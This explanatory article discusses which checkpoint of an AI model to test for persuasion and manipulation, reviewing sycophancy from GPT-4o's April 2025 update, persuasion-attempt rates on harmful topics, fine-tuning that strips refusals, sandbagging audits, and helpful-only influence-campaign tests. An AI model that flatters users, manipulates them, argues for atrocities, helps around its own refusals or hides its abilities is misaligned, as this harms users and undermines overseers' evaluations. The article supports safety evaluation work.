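# Which Version of an AI Model to Test for Persuasion and Manipulation

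## What a checkpoint is and what a persuasion test measures

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text. These assistants can flatter, pressure and mislead people as well as explain and advise, so developers test their models, usually before release, for a dangerous ability to persuade or manipulate. Training a model takes weeks or months and produces a series of saved copies, which differ in what they can do and what they will do when asked. Researchers disagree about which copy to test: the raw model from the first stage of training, a later version that does not refuse harmful requests, or the finished product that the public uses.

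### From raw text to a finished assistant

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one point in training. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run it, test it or train it further, regardless of what the developer later did to the model.

Many companies keep their early checkpoints private, but the Allen Institute for AI releases them for its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes the whole sequence. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that really came next; in symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens). Olmo 3 trained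 this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion "midtraining" tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then went through a shorter stage that added long documents. The checkpoint at the end is the base model, which continues whatever text it is given. People wrote some of its training text to sell things, win arguments or deceive.

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning, which papers often call supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it answers a question where a base model might continue with more questions. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer in each pair more likely. Reasoning training is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes out its steps and an answer, a program checks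 the answer, and the update strengthens whatever led to a correct one. Each stage produces a checkpoint. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, all of post-training took about 9 days, compared with 47 for the earlier training.

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. Developers often mix examples of refusals into the instruction and preference data rather than train refusals in a separate stage, so there may be no checkpoint with all of the assistant's skill and none of its refusals. Some developers deliberately make such a version, called a helpful-only model, which follows instructions and does not refuse harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company tested several snapshots with broad safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. All but the release candidate are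 clearly intermediate versions, meaning checkpoints between the base model and the released one.

The released model is the final checkpoint together with the filters and monitoring around it. A filter is a separate program that reads requests or replies and blocks some of them. Monitoring looks for misuse across many conversations. A developer can change the filters without changing the weights. In 2026, for example, Anthropic released one model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

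Real training runs don't all follow this outline. *Represented but misread*, a 2026 paper on how post-training changes models, lists the checkpoints of Apertus 1.5, an open model that went through instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, preference training and a final alignment stage, in that order. One branch of Olmo 3 skips instruction tuning and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained five specialist versions of its largest model by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model and did the supervised fine-tuning last. "The checkpoint after instruction tuning" can therefore mean a partly trained assistant in one model family and a finished one in another.

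A base model may also have been trained on more than found text. Olmo 3's midtraining data included instructions and written-out reasoning, and the K2 Team put chat-format transcripts of software agents into midtraining. Safety training can also start during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests this and checks whether the resulting models refuse harmless requests. A base model from such a run may refuse requests before any post-training.

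Researchers use the word "base" for different checkpoints. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use it in the usual sense, for the checkpoint before post-training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, use it for models, including GPT-4o, that they or the developer had already trained for conversation. These models lack only the researchers' additional training for persuasion. No participant in that study talked to a raw pretrained model, but a reader who assumed the usual sense of "base" would conclude that such models had changed thousands of people's political opinions.

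### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief. A salesman who shows a client a fund's record and fees is persuading her with reasons and evidence. If he falsely adds that the offer closes tonight, he is manipulating and deceiving her. Many cases are harder to classify, such as a frightening but accurate account of what inflation does to savings, and researchers still dispute where legitimate influence ends.

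Tests of persuasion and manipulation can measure capability, propensity or efficacy. Capability is what someone can get a model to do if they try. Google DeepMind's critical capability level for harmful manipulation, a warning threshold that King (2026) mentions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, is based on capability. Propensity is how often a model does something in given conditions. Efficacy is how much a model's messages change what people believe or do, compared with a control group.

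A model's propensity to manipulate can rise without a detectable gain in efficacy, as Akbulut and colleagues found with Gemini 3 Pro. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive people or invent facts. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies in the first condition contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency, compared with 8.8% in the second. Both conditions moved participants more than a set of information cards did on most measures, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. In a parallel experiment on investment, the instruction to manipulate did make the model more effective on one measure, strengthening a preference people already leaned towards. The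 number of manipulative replies is therefore a poor guide to how many people a model will persuade, though it may still matter to anyone who objects to manipulation itself.

### Four ways to test

The most indirect kind of test measures whether a model can predict what people will choose. Shapira and colleagues took 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, negotiation, persuasion and other repeated games. In the persuasion game a seller knows whether a product is good and sends a message, and a human buyer decides whether to buy, over 20 rounds. The researchers gave each model the history up to a decision and read off the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. For a yes-or-no choice the prediction is

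p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)],

and the score is the correlation between these predictions and what people did. The model writes no message at all, so the same test can run on a base model and on an assistant. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in these games. But forecasting a buyer's answer is one skill and writing the message that changes it is another, and the test covers only the first.

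A second kind of test counts attempts to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) had one model try to persuade another, which played a sceptical human, of a stated belief. The 600 topics ranged from harmless opinions to mass murder. Another model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade, and a separate check identified refusals. The judge agreed with human raters 84% of the time on whether a message was an attempt. It could not reliably grade how strong an attempt was, so the test counts clumsy and skilful attempts equally.

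Games between models do reward success. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, which Kowal and colleagues describe along with similar tests, one model tries to get another to donate money. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other to say a keyword. Such games are cheap to run, and an evaluator can repeat them thousands of times without risk to anyone. But a MakeMePay score depends on how easily the second model gives money, and many researchers doubt that a model's weaknesses resemble a person's.

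Experiments with human participants measure efficacy directly. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 76,977 people in Britain and compared the average opinion of those a model had tried to persuade with that of a control group. Akbulut and colleagues went beyond opinions with a finance experiment in which people divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in pounds or rupees) between a steady fund and a riskier one, talked for at least five exchanges with a model that argued for one of the two, and divided the money again. They could then stake a small bonus on their choice. The conversations made people more likely to switch sides and to stake the bonus than the information cards did. This is the closest of the four to the harm that developers worry about, but it is still far from it, because the funds were fictional, the stake was about a dollar, and researchers cannot ethically talk participants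 into real losses. Efficacy also depends on the audience. The results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every comparison.

### One request, several replies

Suppose an evaluator asks a base model for messages that will talk a retired customer into putting her savings into a fund that will probably lose them. The model would probably just continue the text, perhaps with a second, similar instruction, a news report about investment fraud or, by chance, a sales letter. If the evaluator instead supplies the opening of a conversation between a salesman and a client, the most likely continuation is the salesman's next line, which makes the same checkpoint look persuasive.

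A version with instruction tuning and no refusal training would write the letter. A helpful-only model would too, and would probably write a better one, because preference training tends to polish the prose and reasoning training lets the model work through the customer's likely worries before it writes.

A model with refusal training will probably refuse or give a balanced account of the fund's risks, but the wording of the request matters a good deal. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o tried to persuade in 59 of 100 conversations on plainly harmful topics, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini 3 Pro argued for the riskier fund when instructed to. A model that refuses the blunt request might well comply with a milder one to describe "the advantages of the fund".

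In the released product, a filter may also block the reply, though the checkpoint underneath may have written the whole letter. Someone with weight access (having the weights through an open release, a theft or an insider) can run that checkpoint without the filter. They can also train it further until it stops refusing, and this fine-tuned derivative would probably write the letter too.

### What a low score can mean

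The model gets a low score if it doesn't write the letter or if the letter convinces nobody. It may be unable to write a persuasive letter, or it may be able to but refuse or hold back. It's also possible that the evaluator hasn't found the prompt, tools or training that would bring out the ability. Researchers call this search elicitation.

Kowal and colleagues report a clear case of unwillingness. GPT-4o attempted persuasion in 67% of conversations that promoted human trafficking and refused in 32%. After the researchers fine-tuned it to stop refusing, it attempted persuasion in all of them. Their results for Qwen3-32b, an open model, are harder to interpret. It often replied to harmful topics without refusing or persuading, which could reflect hesitancy or a lack of skill, and the transcripts don't show which.

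Poor elicitation is a particular danger with base models. When Shapira and colleagues rewrote their structured prompts in ordinary prose, the base models put so little probability on the permitted answers that the researchers could not score them. An evaluator who had tried only the prose version would have recorded a failure, even though the same checkpoints had predicted people well in the structured format.

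A model can also score below its real ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and this can be harder to see than a refusal. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that training a model out of explicit refusals may leave hidden underperformance behind. That is a problem for helpful-only models, because evaluators use them to avoid refusals. In the first phase of the study, one team looked for sandbagging by reading transcripts, trying new prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and it misclassified all but one of the models.

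An evaluator can look for the cause of a low score by changing one condition at a time. If the score rises when refusals are removed, they were holding it down, and if it rises with a new prompt format, the problem was the first prompt. A score that stays low through every such change is reasonable evidence that the model lacks the ability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the attempts to raise the score were.

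How much this matters depends on whom the developer is worried about. A fraudster with an ordinary account has to get past the model's refusals and the filters, so a low score caused by either is evidence that the model would give that fraudster little help. It is much weaker evidence about someone who has stolen the weights and can train the refusals away. The developer therefore has to decide which checkpoint's score should count as evidence about each risk.

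## The case for testing the released model

Almost everyone who talks to a language model talks to a released one. In spring 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality for all of them. Those users could not reach the base model or any helpful-only version that OpenAI may have kept. A developer who wants to know how much persuasion and manipulation users will encounter should therefore test the released model, with its refusals, filters and standing instructions in place.

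A rough formula captures the reasoning:

harm ≈ conversations × share with a harmful attempt × average effect of an attempt

A test of raw ability helps estimate only the average effect of a harmful attempt, not how often a model makes one. Suppose one model is twice as persuasive as another but makes a harmful attempt in 1% of conversations, while the weaker model makes one in 90%. With the same traffic, the weaker model does 45 times as much harm. Post-training strongly influences how often a model makes such attempts, and a developer can redo it without changing the base model.

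### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, went through five major updates in its first year, each involving new post-training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update that reached all users on April 25, 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people whether or not they were right. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act impulsively. None of this takes much argument, since someone who half wants to resign tomorrow may need only an enthusiastic reply to do it.

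The problem began in reinforcement learning. OpenAI scores a model's answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a made-up example, a candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.95. The candid answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if both signals count equally, the flattering answer averages 0.775 to the candid answer's 0.70, and the model learns to flatter. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, had together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

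OpenAI had tested this version before launch. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had skewed the training, so it was a poor way to catch the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and its framework for severe risks no longer tracked persuasion. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version.

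OpenAI says the fault came from post-training, so a test of the base model would have given no warning. This is good evidence for testing the released version, though such a test helps little if it doesn't measure the relevant behavior. OpenAI also saw some cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, which an evaluator who tests only the weights would miss. The company later promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

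### What released models will argue for

ChatGPT's users were given the sycophantic model without asking for it. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, studies what happens when someone deliberately asks a released model to persuade. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) is the test Kowal and colleagues ran with a simulated human. They count attempts rather than successes because it would be unethical to try to talk real people into mass murder, and because a message that fails on one person may work on another.

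The 600 topics fall into six equal groups: harmless facts, harmless opinions (cake is better than pie), controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone considers harmful, such as kidnapping for ransom. The simulated human's belief in the statement starts at 20 out of 100 at most, and the tested model always has to argue for the statement. Conversations normally last three rounds, and the main comparison uses the first. Persuasion attempts become rarer in longer conversations as the talk drifts off the subject.

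GPT-4o both plays the human and judges the messages, which could bias the results. To check this, Kowal and colleagues had five different models judge the same conversations, with GPT-4o as the persuader. GPT-4o's attempt rate on the harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65%, depending on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played the human, the range was 57% to 74%. The test can clearly distinguish a model that nearly always refuses from one that nearly always complies, but a ten-point gap between two models may not reflect a real difference.

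Every model argued for harmless facts and opinions on request, and most also argued for conspiracy theories. The models differed much more on plainly harmful topics. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, and the table combines some of its results with the earlier ones.

| Model | Results published | Attempts on plainly harmful topics |
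|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2025 | close to 100% |
| GPT-4o | August 2025 | about 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | about 30% |
| Claude 4 Opus | August 2025 | about 30% |
| GPT-5.1 | February 2026 | close to 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | close to 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | February 2026 | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | February 2026 | about 25% |

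The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that developers can bring this behavior close to zero, but it can easily return, as it did in Gemini. Google began working on the problem after FAR.AI shared its first findings, and *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reported that the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was already more than 50 percentage points less likely to comply than earlier ones. Gemini 3 Pro then complied with almost every request, including requests to promote mass murder and the sexual abuse of children. Google's own safety report also found it more prone to manipulate than earlier models. Across a year of Gemini Pro releases, the rate rose and fell with no overall trend, so a score for one release was a poor guide to the next.

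"The released model" can also mean several things. The reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Gemini 3 Pro usually refused at the high setting and usually complied at a lower one, so an evaluator who tested it only at the high setting would have reported a fairly cautious model. The setting made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. The wording of the instruction mattered less. A plainer version, without the claim that this was research, still produced attempts 75% of the time.

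Kowal and colleagues reached the commercial models through developer interfaces and wrote the models' hidden instructions themselves. These rates are therefore closest to what a propagandist would get by building a chatbot on one of these models, and they don't describe what an ordinary person sees in a chat app. The version of *APE* in Inspect Evals, a public library of model tests, includes a comparison condition without the instruction to persuade, which is nearer to ordinary use.

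*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) also tested a model without telling it to persuade. Researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, further training on harmless examples of persuasion. Afterward, the rate at which it tried to persuade without being asked rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories and from 0% to 4% on plainly harmful topics. A developer who wanted a livelier, more opinionated assistant could produce the same side effect, and would find it only by testing the new version.

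In an experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Several released models, with their standard safeguards on and an instruction that allowed lying, raised belief substantially. GPT-5.2, a later model, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. In FAR.AI's follow-up, its predecessor GPT-5.1 had refused only 15–20% of the time on conspiracies and on undermining human control. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast fits the pattern of large changes between neighbouring releases. Costello and colleagues also found that telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. That instruction doesn't change the model's weights,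 so only a test of the complete product would detect its effect.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in most persuasion experiments have agreed to sit through an argument, unlike people who use an assistant for recipes and spreadsheets. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this difference matters by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second, a comparison group, used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation that openly tried to change their minds.

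Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. Laboratory tests of efficacy call for the same caution, whichever checkpoint a developer tests. How much an assistant changes people's minds in daily life depends on how often a subject comes up and whether they want to discuss it, which a developer can learn only from the product in use. The result is also fairly reassuring about the fear that an assistant with a hidden political agenda could steer its users unnoticed.

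That reassurance is limited. A one-point shift across 10 million users is still 100,000 people, which could decide a close vote. The average effect may have been small because people resisted the arguments or because they seldom talked about economic policy. A chatbot might have more effect on a subject they raised every evening. The policy question also differs greatly from the harms that worried OpenAI after the GPT-4o update. People who ask an assistant for advice about their marriage or health have raised the subject themselves and are already listening to what it says.

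Non-experimental evidence agrees with the eight-week study. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that when one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% replied, and only 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters texted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted, but so many other factors affect elections that this is weak evidence about AI. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that the hard part is getting someone's attention. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) agrees that current systems probably don't outdo professionals in the real world, but stresses how little anyone knows about their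 abilities.

Studies disagree on whether models change people's opinions when nobody has told them to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for a side changed people's views, while models that only discussed the issue had no meaningful effect. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations shifted opinions even without such instructions. Perhaps voice is more persuasive than text, or perhaps the issues differed in how easily opinions could be changed. Either way, a text-only test may not cover everything a company sells.

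### Refusing is not the same as being unable

A model with a low score on APE may still be a skilled persuader. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven released models on political issues with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argues for extreme acts, but it belongs to the most persuasive family in that study. Nobody can safely measure whether the skill carries over to extreme topics, but some of it probably does.

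FAR.AI's own results strengthen the objection. The light fine-tuning that ended GPT-4o's refusals on human trafficking nearly ended them on the other harmful topics too. Across all five kinds of topic, refusal rates fell from 9–39% to 0–2%. Attempts to promote mass murder rose from 48% to 93%, and attempts to promote the sexual assault of minors rose from 54% to 99%. GPT-4o already attempted persuasion on many of these topics, so fine-tuning had less resistance to remove than it would in a model like Claude Opus 4.5. Even so, it would have been wrong to treat GPT-4o's refusals as a limit on what it could do.

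Defenders of release testing can accept all of this. They want to estimate exposure, or what people will actually encounter, and very few people talk to a version altered to stop refusing. Measuring the most a determined attacker can get out of a model won't tell a developer whether an update will encourage millions of users to act on their worst impulses. A high worst-case score can also mislead, because two updates to the same base model may have identical hidden abilities but behave very differently with the public. The versions of GPT-4o before and after April 25 may well have been such a pair.

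The case for testing the released model is strong when the developer keeps the weights and nobody else can train the model. It is weaker when altered versions can spread, which can happen even with a closed model, since customers could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. An estimate of exposure then has to include people who will talk to a fine-tuned version, perhaps without knowing it. But the developer has no usage records for versions that don't exist yet, and the official version's refusal rate is very weak evidence of how they will behave.

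## The case for testing an intermediate version that does not refuse

A developer can't test every altered copy of its model that a customer or a thief might make, but it can make and test one itself. A helpful-only model has gone through most of post-training, so it can follow a long brief, plan and write well. Its score estimates what people would get from the released model if they got past the refusals.

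### Why one test cannot stand in for the other

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) make the fullest argument for testing a version that does not refuse, in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They ask developers to test each model both without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and with them ("post-mitigation").

The test without safeguards estimates what a successful attacker would get. An attacker can fine-tune the model, steal its weights, or use a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse). The test with safeguards measures how well they resist the attacks the evaluators thought of. People keep inventing new jailbreaks, so a model that rarely complies with harmful requests today may comply more often next month.

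A developer can't infer a helpful-only model's test results from the released model's, or vice versa. A refusal from the released model leaves its ability unknown, and even if a helpful-only model runs a propaganda campaign very well, the developer still doesn't know how often the released model would agree to start one.

Bowen and colleagues combine the two results in a grid of capability against compliance. As an illustration, they set the limits at 60% accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge and 20% compliance with dangerous requests. They call these figures arbitrary in their summary of the work, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). The models they placed in each cell are shown in brackets.

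| | Complies with up to 20% of dangerous requests | Complies with more than 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy up to 60% | Low risk, perhaps even with open weights (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Perhaps safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives (none) |
| Accuracy above 60% | Perhaps safe as an online service, if the developer guards the weights and limits fine-tuning (o1) | Needs stronger safeguards before any release (GPT-4o) |

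Capability tests alone would not distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, even though one of them usually refused and the other complied half the time. If a developer tested only refusals, it would treat o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alike, even though someone who stole o1 would gain more dangerous knowledge.

The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability from the released models. They used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that are relevant to weapons but look harmless enough for the models to answer. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these and the other three models with 10–15%.

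With only 39 requests, a 15% rate means about six answers, and its margin of error extends past the 20% limit. The placements also depend heavily on the chosen limits. If the accuracy limit were 80%, all four models would move to the top row, and GPT-4o's classification would change from unfit for release to a warning about the next model. Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of the method, and the results support little more than that.

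Using released models to estimate capability is reasonable if refusals hide knowledge without removing it. The researchers tested this on Llama, Meta's family of open models. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on just 55 harmful requests with detailed answers cut its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 85% to 6%, while its accuracy on the chemistry quiz stayed at 64%.

The shortcut may not work for persuasion. The closest equivalent to a harmless-looking quiz is a test of how well a model predicts people's choices, and in the games that Shapira and colleagues studied, base models predicted choices better than their post-trained versions. A released model's score could therefore be too low. There is also no obvious equivalent to the 60% limit, because researchers have not agreed on how much opinion change makes a model dangerous.

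### Anthropic's influence-campaign test

The clearest example of both tests in persuasion comes from the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic withheld the model from general release mainly because of its hacking ability. The card introduced a test in which a helpful-only version runs a covert influence campaign on simulated social media. The model has tools to operate accounts and must deal with simulated moderators and with opponents who push back.

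In the first of two scenarios, a user tells the model to use accounts that pose as ordinary citizens to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the second, the user tells it to find the divisions between groups in a country and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each group's culture. Each scenario has 70 success criteria, and the score is the average share that the model meets. Some criteria have little to do with argument, such as posting at realistic hours for an account's supposed location or revising messages based on the response. By June, each scenario ran nine times, three at each of three levels of obstruction, according to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.

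| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 67.1% | 46.8% |

Mythos Preview met about 42 of the 70 criteria in the voter scenario. Anthropic still judged that the model would need substantial human direction for most steps, because it could not by itself manage a network of fake personas, coordinate their posts or deceive people on a large scale. Outside evaluators reached similar results. The fully trained version scored close to 0% because it generally refused from the start.

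Tests of the released models alone would have put all six at about the same level. They would not have shown the growth in ability between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. They also would not have shown that Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 in the June results, even though Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained. General ability evidently does not fully predict performance at this kind of work. The accounts that Mythos 5 ran had activity patterns that were easier to detect, and it struggled to coordinate them once the simulated platforms had flagged them.

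Anthropic compares the results with two levels of risk. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached Tier 2, and it rated the overall risk as low partly because the fully trained version refused. It therefore used both measurements, much as Bowen and colleagues recommend.

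That summer Anthropic revised the test. The campaign now lasts several simulated weeks, and the score is the median of eight attempts at the hardest level, out of 32 points, so the new figures aren't comparable with the percentages above. In September Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had scored 29.5 on voter suppression and 28.5 on polarization, against 24 and 23.5 for Mythos 5 on the same test. The Mythos 5.1 scores fell in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive. The model was so close to the maximum score that the test could no longer separate levels of ability near the threshold. In addition, another Claude model played the people it was trying to influence, whereas the definition of Tier 2 depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and keep the beliefs it gives them.

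The second, more serious reservation is that a model could run a large and well-disguised network of accounts that persuades nobody. Low reply rates, like those in the midterm texting campaign, suggest that this could easily happen. The test is therefore weak evidence about how many votes would change, though it is good evidence about how much labor a propagandist would save.

Anthropic kept the test in later cards. Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 results, it reported that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5 was more capable on the test than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November card, lists a section on influence campaigns.

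The near-zero scores of the fully trained models also need careful interpretation, because both scenarios openly break Anthropic's rules and are easy to recognize. The company's separate tests on elections include subtler approaches. Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.67% of single harmful requests, but it responded appropriately in only 90% of longer conversations. In one case it repeatedly declined to write a roster of invented supporters, but explained how to put one together as it declined. Mythos 5 wrote voter outreach scripts that posed as messages from local people, even though it had noted in its reasoning that this might be deceptive. A propagandist who breaks a campaign into modest requests would probably get more help than the near-zero scores suggest, and the helpful-only result gives some idea of how much more the model could provide.

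A new model can also be more capable of harm while its safeguards are weaker. With most of the safety training removed, Opus 5.5 was better than Opus 5 at running campaigns. The version with full safety training handled long conversations about influence operations less well than Opus 5 had. Testing only one version of Opus 5.5 would have missed one of these changes.

### Testing before the model is finished

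A developer that waits for the final checkpoint may discover a problem only days before launch. If it tests an early candidate, it still has time to change the training, build better filters or hold the model back.

Mythos Preview is an example of this. Anthropic could see early in training that the model was strong, so it held a 24-hour review of the model's behavior before letting staff use it widely. It made the first early version available internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the system card came out. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, and Anthropic decided to offer it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. A developer that found an alarming ability to manipulate people, rather than to hack, would need a similar interval before release.

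Persuasion testing might need more time because the best tests use human participants. The covert-persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues ran for eight weeks, longer than the time between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and the publication of its system card. The cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were only three weeks apart. At that pace, a developer that wants evidence from human participants before launch will usually have to collect it on an unfinished version. Google has also used earlier versions in its testing.

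The result carries over to the released model only if later training changes the model little. In the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one more round of post-training made an acceptable assistant sycophantic. Smaller changes are common. Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude Opus 5 throughout its post-training, and staff who tried them complained of a condescending tone, especially in the earlier ones. People probably resist an assistant that talks down to them, so an experiment on one of those snapshots might have underestimated how persuasive the finished model would be.

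Developers test a helpful-only version to measure the model's skill at persuasion and manipulation, so the result still applies if they later train the model to refuse more. It may no longer apply if they train the model further on reasoning or add a reward for answers that users like.

A developer can run the slow experiment with people on the early candidate, then run a quick automated test on both that candidate and a non-refusing version of the final model. If the automated scores are close, the human result probably still applies to the final model. If the final model scores clearly higher, the human result is better treated as a minimum. The automated test must leave room for higher scores, though, and Anthropic's campaign test no longer leaves much room for its strongest models.

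### Objections

Developers often justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. A developer could argue either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that its safeguards reliably prevent harm, so a safety case may need only one kind of test. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should run both kinds, because tests should also help them plan. Refusal rates on a weak model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a strong one, and capability tests show how much harm the model could do if the safeguards fail.

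Anthropic's results support this reply. In April its strongest helpful-only model still needed a person for most steps of a campaign, but by September another helpful-only model scored near the top of a revised test. A developer that had relied only on its model's inability to run a campaign in the spring would have needed strong safeguards by the autumn, with little evidence about how well they worked.

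Another objection is that keeping a helpful-only model is dangerous. Thieves would want it, and the developer may have to make it outside its normal training process, where security could be weaker. Bowen and colleagues think that strict access controls can address these risks. For a model with open weights, the extra risk is small because anyone can train an equivalent version with a few dozen examples.

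The grid also assumes that the danger comes from a person who misuses the model. The released model is still the one to test for manipulation that nobody asked for.

A harder problem is that the helpful-only version may be less skilled than the model it represents. A developer that has mixed refusals into the rest of its post-training can either train a separate version without the refusal examples or fine-tune the final model to stop refusing. The separate version may miss some of the reasoning training that the final model gets. Fine-tuning keeps that training but may damage some of the model's skills.

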